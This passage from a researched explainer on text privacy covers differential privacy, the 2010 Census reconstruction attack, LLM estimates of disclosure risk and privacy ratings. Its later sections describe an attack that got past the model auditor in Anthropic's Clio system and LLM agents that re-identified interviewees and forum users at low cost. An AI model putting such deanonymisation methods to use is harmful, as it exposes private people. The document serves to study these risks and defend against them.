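The usual way to satisfy the formula for a count is to add random noise. Suppose 40 doctors in a study have had treatment for burnout. Changing one doctor's data changes the count by at most 1. Dwork calls this maximum change the sensitivity. The procedure draws noise from a symmetric exponential distribution, which makes large errors rarer than small ones. The average size of the error is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1, the published count is off by 1 on average, and by more than 3 about 5% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, which would badly distort a count of 40 but hardly matter for a count of 40,000.

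The formula also limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. Suppose a former colleague thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular doctor's record says "treated for burnout", which is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the colleague should multiply those odds by how many times more likely the published output is if the record says this than if it doesn't. At ε = 1 that factor is at most 2.718, so the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. A belief of 50% can rise to at most 73%. These limits hold even if the colleague already knows everyone else's record.

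The calculation assumes that D and D′ differ in the contents of one person's record. Some versions of the definition instead compare a dataset that includes the person with one that leaves them out. Under those versions, changing an answer takes two steps, removing the old record and adding the new one, so the 1% belief can rise to 6.9%.

Unlike k-anonymity, the guarantee also gives a limit for several releases together. If independent procedures use the same people's data, their ε values add up, which is why statisticians speak of a privacy-loss budget. For releases at ε = 1 each, the limits are:

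| Releases | Total ε | Highest level a 1% belief can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.6% |

The two hospitals whose tables jointly revealed a patient's diagnosis could each have used such a procedure without consulting the other, and the sum of their budgets would still have limited what the employer could learn. Someone still has to keep that total small, because if a data holder answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an attacker can average the answers and remove most of the noise. The same applies to a system that answers many questions about one set of records.

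### Rebuilding the 2010 Census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 Census after its own staff simulated an attack on the 2010 one. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account.

In 2010 the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. Many of them described single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which had only one resident. Before publishing, the Bureau swapped some households' records between locations and kept the method and swapping rate secret. When it released individual records, it included only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It didn't apply these last two limits to the statistics because it assumed that totals reveal less than individual records.

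The attack reconstructed individual records from the tables. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table listed the person as White, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. Combined, the tables gave a complete record that none of them contained alone.

For larger blocks, an attacker needs software to reconstruct the records. Each published count becomes an equation for the number of residents with a given combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, and a program searches for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations. In one Alabama block of 16 people, only one set of records fits. It contains one White man aged 67 to 69 and no other man of that age, so a neighbour who knows his age and address can work out his race and ethnicity.

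Abowd and colleagues rebuilt records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables and compared them with the answers the Bureau held before swapping. The two agreed on block, sex, race, ethnicity and exact age for 46.6% of the records, and for 91.9% when age was grouped into the 38 bands that the block tables support.

Rebuilt records have no names, so the next step was to match them by block, sex and age to a list with names. The attacker could then add race and ethnicity to each matched person. Abowd and colleagues call each match a putative re-identification, and a confirmed one if the race and ethnicity agreed with the person's real census answers. They tried two lists. One combined data that four companies were selling around 2010. The other used census data on who lived where, with their sex and age, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

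| Attacker's list | Putative matches | Confirmed matches | Share of putative matches confirmed | Same share when guessing the block's commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 166.1 million (57.9% of the list) | 68.5 million (23.9%) | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Census-quality data | 267.8 million (97.0%) | 208.5 million (75.5%) | 77.9% | 76.6% |

The last column shows that an attacker with the commercial list would have done better to ignore the rebuilt records and assume that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block.

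### How much of the matching was chance

Two outside researchers, Ruggles and Van Riper, had raised this problem when the Bureau released its early results. Their paper, *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), compared the Bureau's work to a clinical trial without a control group, because the Bureau didn't report how many matches to expect by chance. They simulated an attacker who assigned ages and sexes at random in their national proportions, and assumed the attacker would get race and ethnicity right 78% of the time, because on average 78% of people share the majority answer in their block. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) reports that the simulated attacker matched 41% of records on all five details, close to the Bureau's figure for exact age.

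The Bureau's reply, *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023), identifies a serious fault in the simulation. It counted a guess as correct if anyone in the block had the guessed age and sex, and could count the same resident repeatedly. Under that scoring, an attacker who always guesses "50-year-old woman" succeeds about 57% of the time, although such women were less than 1% of the population. The Bureau's own comparison let each real person match only one rebuilt record.

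That answers the 41% figure but not the demand for a control group. Abowd and colleagues supplied one and found that the national totals can't distinguish a breach from a good guess. They give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents gave their race as White alone. As in the smoking study, anyone who guesses this about a resident will probably be right whether or not she took part, so a correct guess reveals nothing about her own census form.

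The stronger evidence concerns people who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues looked at residents whose race and ethnicity were not the most common in their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. With the commercial list, the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 95.4% of those it matched. Guessing the most common answer was right 3.3% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20.9% of the time. With the census-quality list, the attack matched 2.4 million of these people and was correct for 95.2% of them. If their answers had been left out of the tables, the attack would have had no records of them to reconstruct.

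Abowd and colleagues picked out this group using the confidential answers. An outsider would have to look for unusual residents in the rebuilt records, some of which swapping had put in the wrong place. The outsider might therefore be right less often, and also couldn't confirm the matches without another source of correct answers.

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so any one of them proves little. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating, from public data alone, how far two solutions could differ. With ages grouped into bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had exactly one solution. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file used to produce the tables.

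*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues reply that many breaches go unreported and that the Bureau generally doesn't confirm suspected ones. Neighbours can often guess a person's race and ethnicity, but Abowd and colleagues note that the same method, applied to the 2010 household tables, could reveal that a child was adopted or that a household had more people than its lease allowed.

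On this evidence, the attack was no better than guessing for most Americans but very effective against a minority who stood out in their area. The Bureau's swapping failed to protect these people, even though it was supposed to.

### Noise in 2020 and the ban in 2026

Abowd and colleagues then applied the noise settings that the Bureau had approved for its main 2020 tables to the 2010 data and repeated the attack. For the same vulnerable group, accuracy with the commercial list fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about what proportional guessing achieves. Swapping half of all homes instead of adding noise left accuracy at 76.4%.

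Many people who used the figures disliked the noise. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the new system's aim but found that it had substantially delayed releases, led to sizable cuts in the available data and reduced the quality of some of the remaining data.

The Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, went much further in June 2026. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids noise in any statistical product that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis disseminates. It makes coarsening, such as rounding or wider age groups, the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, but not products already published,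 including the 2020 Census. The Bureau plans to publish a demonstration of new methods in mid-2027, ahead of the 2030 Census.

This rules out differential privacy for new products, because a procedure without randomness can satisfy the formula only if it ignores the data. Johnson and Bowen say in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves review closer to the standards of the 1980 Census. The reconstruction undid one form of coarsening, which was adding people up into block totals. Much coarser tables could resist the attack, but they would give local planners less information. The Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and small groups.

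### What the guarantee leaves open

The mathematics does not fix ε, and for the 2020 Census it was a policy decision. Early demonstration files used 4.0 for data on persons, which the Census Bureau later raised to 10.3 (*New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 17.14 for the person tables used in redistricting and 2.47 for housing units, a total of 19.61. Data users had asked for more accuracy, and a larger ε means less noise.

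At ε = 17.14, exp(ε) is about 28 million. The formula would allow a 1% belief to rise to 99.9996%, which is no protection in practice. That is a worst case, and this ε is the total for many separate tables, so an attacker after one fact will usually gain much less. The National Academies say only that the protection achieved at such high values is "harder to know". The best evidence that the 2020 settings work is therefore the repeated attack, even though a formal guarantee was supposed to make testing individual attacks unnecessary.

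Connections between people's records cause a different problem, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala raised in 2011. Suppose ten people live together and a very contagious illness has infected either all of them or none. A procedure with ε = 1 publishes the number of cases at their address, adding noise with an average size of 1. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the household was infected should raise that to 99.6% after seeing a published count of 10.

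The procedure has met its guarantee, since the other nine residents' data would have revealed almost as much if one resident had stayed out. Dwork acknowledges that for a group of *c* people the factor grows from exp(ε) to exp(ε*c*), so protection weakens as the group gets larger. But the resident's illness is now obvious, even though her own record didn't expose it. The definition treats a fact about one kitchen the same way as the smoking study's fact about all smokers, though most people would call only the disclosure about the kitchen a breach.

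The formula compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but a developer may apply it to one visit, one message or one document instead. A published ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher says which of these it protects. If a doctor gives five interviews and the procedure protects each interview at ε = 1, the limit for the doctor is ε = 5. An attacker's 1% belief about something she mentions in all five could then rise to 60%, rather than the 2.7% that ε = 1 would allow.

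Software can also fail to do what the mathematics requires, and a misprint in Dwork's 2006 paper shows how easily this could happen. The paper's theorem implies that the size of the noise must be at least the sensitivity divided by ε, but a sentence shortly after the proof inverts the fraction. A programmer who followed that sentence for a count at ε = 0.1 would add noise of size 0.1 where the theorem requires 10, and the true ε would be 10. Jarmin and colleagues describe mistakes in older agency systems that were found only because other sources on the same population disagreed. Without such sources, they argue, outsiders may be unable to find an error unless the code is public. The Bureau published its code for 2020 but had kept the details of its 2010 swapping secret.

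*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, to help organisations assess privacy claims and the hazards of putting the mathematics into practice. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. That promise is far too strong. Even a correct differential privacy procedure only limits how much one person's data change the odds, and the limit may be a factor of 2.7 or 28 million.

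### Why nobody can find the guarantee in the output

Suppose a hospital publishes the sentence "40 doctors had treatment for burnout". The 40 might be an exact count, or a true count of 38 plus noise. The sentence is the same in both cases, but only the procedure that adds noise satisfies differential privacy. A reader can't check this from the sentence, because the definition of differential privacy compares how likely an output is under two datasets, and the reader has one output from one dataset.

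An output can look more or less risky than it is. If a program invents a nephrologist in Brisbane without consulting any records, the text may look alarmingly specific, but the program has ε = 0. Another program might write "the doctor reported no health problems" whenever that is true and omit the sentence otherwise. Its summary of a doctor with burnout would not mention health, and a reader who knows how the program works could infer that the doctor had reported a health problem. A model judging the finished text would probably rate the invented nephrologist as the greater risk.

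Someone with access to the procedure can test it by running it many times with and without a person's record. If a phrase appears in 40% of the outputs with the record and 5% without it, the ratio is 8, which contradicts a claim of ε = 1 with negligible δ. The synthetic census tables that revealed one person's country of birth would contradict almost any such claim. But a test can only disprove the guarantee, because a phrase nobody checked may still violate it. To establish the guarantee, someone has to prove that the method satisfies the formula and check that the code follows the method.

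Even a perfect proof would be of limited use for text that a model writes about one person. Suppose a procedure summarises an interview with a doctor at ε = 1 and δ = 0, and mentions burnout 90% of the time when the doctor has had treatment for it. Since it omits burnout the other 10% of the time, it can omit it at most 27% of the time (e × 10%) for a doctor who has never had it. It would have to report burnout for such doctors at least 73% of the time. Differentially private text generation can avoid this problem by learning from many people's records at once, but a summary of one interview uses only one person's. If the summary is accurate enough to be useful, it can't have a strong guarantee for that person, and someone still has to judge what it reveals.

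## Asking a model for a population count or a privacy rating

The most direct way to judge a text's disclosure risk is to ask a model. A developer can ask how many people fit the description in the text, or ask for a privacy rating, a score (usually from 1 to 5) for how private the text seems. Researchers can check a count, at least roughly, because it refers to an actual number of people. A rating is easier to get, but it is much less clear what a correct one would be.

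### How a model counts people without a register

Zheng and colleagues call their counting method BRANCH. It starts from a population that somebody could look up, then multiplies by the share of people who have each further detail. For the summary about the nephrologist in her late thirties who moved from Ireland to Brisbane, the steps would go roughly like this, with invented figures throughout:

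1. The model puts the details in order, with places and broad details first. It prefers an order that suits published statistics. The share of nephrologists who are women is easier to find than the share of women who are nephrologists.
2. It decides which details depend on which. Doctors spend years in training before they specialise, so the model should estimate age among nephrologists, not among Brisbane residents in general.
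3. It turns each detail into a statistical question and splits up the awkward ones. For "late thirties", it might take the share of nephrologists in their thirties (40%) and halve it.
4. It answers each question from what it learned in training and says how confident it is. Where confidence is low, it simplifies the question. It is unlikely to know how many women nephrologists in their late thirties came from Ireland, so it uses the share among all nephrologists in Brisbane.
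5. A short program multiplies the answers. With 80 nephrologists, of whom 40% are women, 20% are in their late thirties and 5% come from Ireland, the result is 80 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.32 expected matches.

An estimate of a third of a person is too low, because the woman herself fits the description. Her risk depends on whether anyone else does. If each of the other 79 nephrologists has the same 0.4% chance of fitting, there is about a 73% chance that she is the only one. A reader who knew these details about all 80 would pick her correctly about 86% of the time.

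The simplification in step 4 can change the answer a lot. Suppose Irish doctors mostly emigrate in their thirties, and so make up 20% of the nephrologists in this age group but only 5% of the total. The expected number of matches is then 1.3, four times as high. Zheng and colleagues found a similar mistake when o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, worked through a post without BRANCH. The post's writer was autistic and had social anxiety. The model used a 10% rate of social anxiety, but the rate among autistic people is about 50%.

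The summary also mentions treatment for burnout, and mental health is one of the categories that BRANCH counts. If 10% of nephrologists are in treatment, the expected number falls to 0.03. But a reader trying to find out about the treatment can't use it to narrow the search. BRANCH doesn't account for readers with partial knowledge, such as a coworker, and Zheng and colleagues leave that problem to future work. A publisher would learn more from a count that leaves out the fact it wants to protect. Even that count would miss some attribute disclosure because, as with k-anonymity, a large matching group doesn't protect its members if they all share the secret.

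### How close the estimates came

The dataset has 220 documents. The test used 106 of them: 66 Reddit posts and 40 chatbot conversations, all containing details that real people had revealed about themselves. The researchers kept their model-written posts for training.

Nobody knows how many people in the world match the details in a Reddit post, so annotators worked out reference values by hand. They listed the details, decided how these depended on one another, looked up statistics and multiplied them. They did this at least twice for each document, which gave 230 reference values for the test. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of five of the reference value. In the table, "risk understated" means the estimated number of matching people was more than five times the reference value, and "risk overstated" means it was less than a fifth of it.

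| Method | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 5 | Within a factor of 10 | Risk understated | Risk overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH, o3-mini | 40% | 73% | 81% | 12% | 15% |
| BRANCH, GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | 78% | 12% | 21% |
| Ordinary reasoning, o3-mini | 34% | 59% | 67% | 24% | 17% |
| Ordinary reasoning, GPT-4o | 32% | 55% | 63% | 33% | 12% |
| Ordinary reasoning, o1-preview | 33% | 56% | 64% | 8% | 36% |
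| Second human annotator (10% of posts) | 51% | 79% | 86% | – | – |

With o3-mini, BRANCH was correct 72.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over o3-mini and GPT-4o, BRANCH seriously understated the risk in 12% of cases and ordinary reasoning in 28%. In the worst example Zheng and colleagues describe, o3-mini with ordinary reasoning estimated that 2,500,000 people fit a post when the true number was 1. In another post, the writer named a business that only one person could own. The model assumed that one person in 10,000 would use such a name and arrived at 250 people.

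BRANCH helped most with complicated texts. On those with four or more details, it was correct 74% of the time with o3-mini, compared with 55% for ordinary reasoning. Part of the gain came from recognising which details depend on each other. GPT-4o's score fell from 67% to 55% when BRANCH had to treat every detail as unrelated to the others, and to 63% when it had to treat every detail as dependent on all the earlier ones.

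A second annotator came within a factor of five only 79% of the time, so BRANCH is not far behind a person doing the same task. But an error within that range can change a release decision when few people fit a text. If five people fit, a reader who knows the details has a 20% chance of picking the right one. An estimate of 25 people counts as correct but implies a 4% chance, so the text would pass a 9% release threshold that it should fail. BRANCH is better at ranking. Its order had a correlation of 0.87 with the reference order with o3-mini, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.74 for ordinary reasoning.

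The reference values are estimates. To check the procedure, annotators applied it to 100 groups whose size appears in census or university records, without consulting those records. Their answers were off by 22% on average, about the same as the census figures' average error margin of 25%. So multiplying shares works when good statistics exist. Posts are harder because they mention details, such as having two knee injuries, for which there may be no statistics. The annotators also broke the problem down in the same way as BRANCH, so BRANCH may score higher partly because it shares their assumptions.

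When o3-mini understated the risk, 31% of the texts fit fewer than ten people. Zheng and colleagues point out that these cases are less than 4% of all the estimates, but that total includes texts that fit millions of people and were never likely to expose anyone. The error rate among texts that fit fewer than ten people must be higher, and those are the texts a publisher most needs to catch.

Better knowledge of statistics might not help much. On questions about a single detail, o3-mini and GPT-4o were off by about 17% on average, which is already better than the census margins. With o3-mini, the largest share of BRANCH's errors (46%) came from writing questions too specific to answer, and 21% came from leaving out details that should have counted. Web search barely helped, with the best search-based system correct 67.4% of the time, against 67.0% for GPT-4o without search. For 71% of the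 questions, the first ten results contained no relevant evidence, and some results misled the model. One gave the share of women who had experienced domestic violence in the past year as 1.3%, and the model used this as the share who had ever experienced it, which is at least 25%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable and may be much better at choosing details and framing questions, but they would still face the same shortage of published statistics about unusual combinations of details.

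### Finding the details in the first place

In the main test, the models received a list of the personal details that annotators had marked in each document. On the Reddit posts, using ordinary reasoning, GPT-4o's share of correct estimates fell from 57% to 50% when it had to find the details itself.

A real system would need software to draw up the list. Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, had 21 Reddit users run a disclosure detector on two of their own posts. The users agreed that 58% of the details it flagged were real disclosures. They also wanted it to catch details it had no category for, such as the date of a specific event, which can let an acquaintance recognise someone.

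Some of the users changed their age, gender or location when they posted, to protect themselves. A count based on such a post estimates how many people match the false details, not how many match the user's real ones. A model summarising an interview is better placed because it can compare its summary with the transcript, but it can still miss a detail that should be included in the count, such as a passing mention of a conference talk.

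Most of the users liked the detector anyway, and they asked for a ranking of how serious each threat was, which a count could provide. They changed only 15% of the flagged passages. Often they had judged the risk worth taking because the post needed the detail, and an estimate of k isn't enough to decide that.

### When repeated runs disagree

Zheng and colleagues claim in a heading that language models are "well-calibrated for privacy risk estimation". Their evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4o ran BRANCH five times on each Reddit post. The average of the five counts was correct 86% of the time when the counts were close together and 49% of the time when they varied widely.

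The experiment shows that disagreement between runs helps to sort good estimates from bad ones. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the models are calibrated, because they stated no probability of being correct. If a model had attached 99% confidence to the stable estimates and 95% to the unstable ones, it would have been badly overconfident, but the 86% and 49% would be the same. Turning disagreement into calibrated probabilities requires cases with known answers, which is the idea behind conformal calibration.

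Sorting the estimates by how much they vary across repeated runs is still useful. The unstable group made up a little under half of the estimates and contained about three quarters of the errors, so a publisher who had a person check that group would find far more mistakes than by checking the same number of texts at random. Five out of six of the most serious understatements, on texts that describe fewer than ten people, also had high variance. In the stable group, however, about one estimate in seven was wrong by more than a factor of five, and the repeated runs gave no sign of the error.

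The source of the disagreement also matters. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o re-estimated only the statistics, using the same details and questions each time. The gap between stable and unstable estimates then shrank to 8 percentage points (71% against 63%). Apparently the most informative disagreements are about which details to count and how they relate, so a developer who repeats only the last step to save money loses most of the warning that an estimate may be wrong.

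### Surprise as an older signal

Before researchers asked models for counts, they tried using token probabilities, which takes less computation. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text around it. An unexpected token carries more information, so it may also do more to identify someone. In a footballer's biography, for example, a surname is much harder to predict from context than the word "winger".

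In *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators*, Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on human-written Wikipedia biographies and European Court of Human Rights cases. They hid each personal detail in turn and recorded the probability that the language model BERT assigned to the missing words. A second program used these probabilities and the type of detail to predict whether a human annotator would have masked that detail. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if a method masks most of what the annotators masked and little else.

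On the biographies, the best version scored 0.91, and masking every detail scored 0.89. On the court cases, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, and a simpler version of the program did slightly worse than masking everything. The most useful input was the type of detail, because annotators masked some types much more often than others. In the court cases overall, the words that annotators masked were hardly more surprising than the words they left alone.

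Surprise can differ from disclosure risk because it depends on the surrounding text rather than on the population. After a paragraph about dialysis, "nephrologist" is easy to predict, but it still narrows the residents of a city to a few dozen people. The number of days a court adjourned a hearing may be impossible to predict and still not help a stranger identify anyone. Surprise also treats each detail separately, although quasi-identifiers are dangerous mainly in combination.

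Papadopoulou and colleagues tried to handle combinations by hiding one detail and checking whether another became harder to predict. In a biography of an American television producer, for example, hiding "television producer" made "American" much less predictable. The method worked no better than masking everything, and on the court cases its scores were identical to that baseline. It measures how strongly two phrases are associated in language, but a rare combination may consist of phrases with no association, such as "Ireland" and "Brisbane".

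All of these scores measure agreement with human masking choices, and nobody tried to identify the people in the texts. The annotators agreed only moderately about what to mask, so a method could lose points by making a defensible choice.

### Rating how private a text seems

A privacy rating doesn't require a statistical estimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025), the largest comparison so far of models and people, had 13 models and 677 people from 45 countries rate 250 texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Each text received about 55 human ratings. People wrote all of the texts, which included Enron emails, restaurant reviews, tweets and posts on mental health forums.

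The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.39 among the people, 0.58 among all 13 models, and 0.84 among the seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agreement between the two smallest open models was 0.13, so small models are a poor choice for this job even if a developer wants to keep the texts on its own computers.

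Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models may be more objective than people on this question. The agreement figures don't establish that, because models can agree and all be wrong, particularly if they learned from similar data. The three OpenAI models agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98. They gave the 25 tweets an average of 1.0, the lowest possible rating, while people gave them 1.6. If people gave higher ratings because they noticed something that could identify a writer, all three models missed it.

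On average, the models rated texts as slightly more private than people did (2.6 against 2.4), but this does not mean that models are generally cautious. The smallest Llama model averaged 3.6, which raised the overall figure, while five of the seven closed models averaged below the human raters. A developer who chose one of those five for a margin of safety would get ratings that are, on average, less cautious than people's.

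The models matched the average human rating of a text much better than they matched individual raters. This makes them useful for predicting how people in general will feel about a text, and their ratings cost less than $20, compared with £2,031 for the human ratings. But the average opinion of 55 strangers doesn't measure disclosure risk, which depends on facts they are unlikely to know, such as how many kidney specialists work in Brisbane.

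For seven of the ten collections, the researchers trained a small model to guess who wrote a text or, in one collection, the writer's gender. They used its confidence to choose a mixture of easy and hard texts. That confidence is also a crude measure of how much a text gives away. Comparing the ratings with it would have been a more demanding test, but the researchers compared them with people's opinions instead.

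### Sensitive or identifying

People disagree partly because the rating scale combines two properties: how sensitive the information is and whether it identifies someone. The scale describes a text at level 5 as containing "highly sensitive information, such as direct personal identifiers". One participant explained, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others went by topic and rated anything about mental health as private. Both approaches follow the instructions, but they would lead to opposite ratings for an anonymous post about depression.

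The nephrologist's interview might contain the sentence "I've been in treatment for burnout since the spring", which is sensitive but fits a great many people. It might also contain "I moved from Ireland to run a dialysis unit in Brisbane". Nobody would mind sharing that, but it may fit only one person. The harm comes from publishing the two sentences together. A rater could reasonably give each a 3, and an editor couldn't tell from those ratings that removing the location from the second sentence would solve most of the problem.

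The models' written explanations usually covered both how sensitive a text was and how easily it could be traced to someone, but the models then combined the two into one number, which loses the distinction. Separate scores would preserve it, though scoring how identifying a text is would raise the same question about the population that BRANCH is meant to answer.

A small study shows how much depends on the wording of the question, even when it asks only about identification. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that removes personal details from a user's request before sending it to a remote model. The researchers used a program to label which requests contained combinations of details that could identify someone. Two of the three authors then judged 50 requests by hand. The requests were synthetic, and all the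 personal details in them were invented.

The two raters agreed with each other on every text. Their agreement with the program, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was −0.083, slightly worse than chance. This was because the program flagged only combinations of quasi-identifiers, such as a place together with an occupation, while the raters also counted a full address or a phone number, since either leads to one person.

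Once Hu and colleagues changed the label to include such direct identifiers, kappa rose to 0.696, and the raters agreed with the label on 47 of the 50 texts. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the new label marked 46 of the texts as identifying, and a rater who said "identifying" every time would have matched it almost as often.

The three remaining disagreements were over banking requests that each gave an occupation, an income, a city, a length of employment and an amount of money. The program flagged all three, but both raters thought that each description could fit more than one person. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the program being cautious. It could equally be the raters being too relaxed about text with no name or address, which is a common mistake with quasi-identifiers. Neither the program nor the raters had counted how many people would match, and the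 raters' agreement doesn't establish that number, especially if they work in the same research group.

### A model that approves summaries for release

In these studies, the judges read texts that other people or programs produced. Anthropic has used a privacy rating on text written by its own models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets the company study how people use its Claude models without reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few users. Another model then writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.

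At the end, a model acting as privacy auditor rates each description from 1 to 5. On this scale, which is the reverse of Meisenbacher's, 1 means the text contains direct identifiers such as names, and 5 means it contains only general details. A rating of 3 or more is acceptable. The auditor is one of several protections, and the idea is that a private detail would have to get past all of them.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and ran it on real chats from a public dataset, to which they added synthetic medical conversations as targets. Their attacker could also add conversations to the data, and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker recovered the target's medical history from the published descriptions in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack reported an answer, it was almost always right. The model auditor failed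 to detect major leaks.

The 65% is the best result for an attacker with several advantages. To make evaluation easier, the attacker also had a list of diseases the target might have. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them, such as 100,000, and Anthropic's real system can handle far more. Annamalai and colleagues didn't attack the live system. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

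In August 2026, Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers in a pilot programme and published descriptions of clusters from it. Anthropic also had an outside team test the system's privacy, and reported that the testers were "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test didn't cover an attacker who can both add conversations and see the results, and that opening the system to outsiders makes such an attacker more likely.

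Both findings can be true, since they concern different attackers. The auditor's failure is harder to explain away, because its job was to catch what the earlier steps missed. A description such as "people in their late thirties asking about fatigue after a kidney diagnosis" contains no name or address, and it would deserve a good rating if it summarised 400 conversations. But the wording would be the same if the diagnosis came from a single conversation. The auditor is given only the description, so its approval is only as reliable as the assumption that the description draws on many people's conversations.

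## Testing a text by having a model try to identify its subject

A developer can ask a model to work out who a text is about and then check the answer, rather than asking it how revealing the text seems. This is the motivated intruder test with a model in place of the hired tester. Given the nephrologist's summary and a search engine, the model might return her name, somebody else's name, a short list of names or nothing. By repeating the test on many texts whose subjects are already known, the developer can measure how often the model succeeds.

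Researchers usually report recall, the share of people the attacker identifies correctly, and precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right. An attacker who reads 100 summaries, names 40 people and gets 36 right has a recall of 36% and a precision of 90%. Publishers can use recall to see how many people the texts expose, and precision to see how far an attacker can rely on an answer. Precision also matters to bystanders, because a wrong answer can attribute one doctor's burnout to another doctor who never gave an interview.

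### From guessing attributes to finding names

The first experiments asked models to infer personal attributes, not names. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. The researchers produced the reference answers by reading the same comments, and could search the web for the harder ones. GPT-4's first guess matched the reference answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. In an example modelled on the real comments, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

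Staab and colleagues then used a commercial Microsoft tool to remove places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool was supposed to delete every mention of a place. The tool worked best on attributes that users had stated outright, where accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. For the two dozen or so attributes that people had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%.

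A publisher who checks only whether the wording has changed can miss details that still identify the subject. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested cleaned versions of chatbot conversations and of patient descriptions from medical exam questions. Their attacker knew three facts about a person, worded differently from the original, and used them to search for that person's record. For the patient descriptions, the attacker found the right record 92% of the time before cleaning and 79% of the time after Microsoft's tool had removed personal information. A model then compared the retrieved record with the original, fact by fact. On a scale where 1 means nothing leaked, the cleaned descriptions scored 0.26, which Xin and colleagues interpret as 74% of the information remaining available.

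The same cleaned descriptions scored 0.73 on a measure based on shared wording, which looks much safer. But the original descriptions scored 0.71, so the measure hardly distinguished cleaned text from uncleaned text.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify these 24 scientists by having a model with web search look for the publications. The model rated its confidence in the match "very high" in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the interviews with the papers. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

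That is 25% of the selected interviews but about 5% of the interviews with scientists. It isn't quite a count of named people, because a thesis identifies its author but a paper with four authors leaves four candidates. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

### Searching among thousands of candidates

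Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had an agent try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about past research in the same interviews. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. To test cases where they could be sure of the answer, they also found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a description of each user, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

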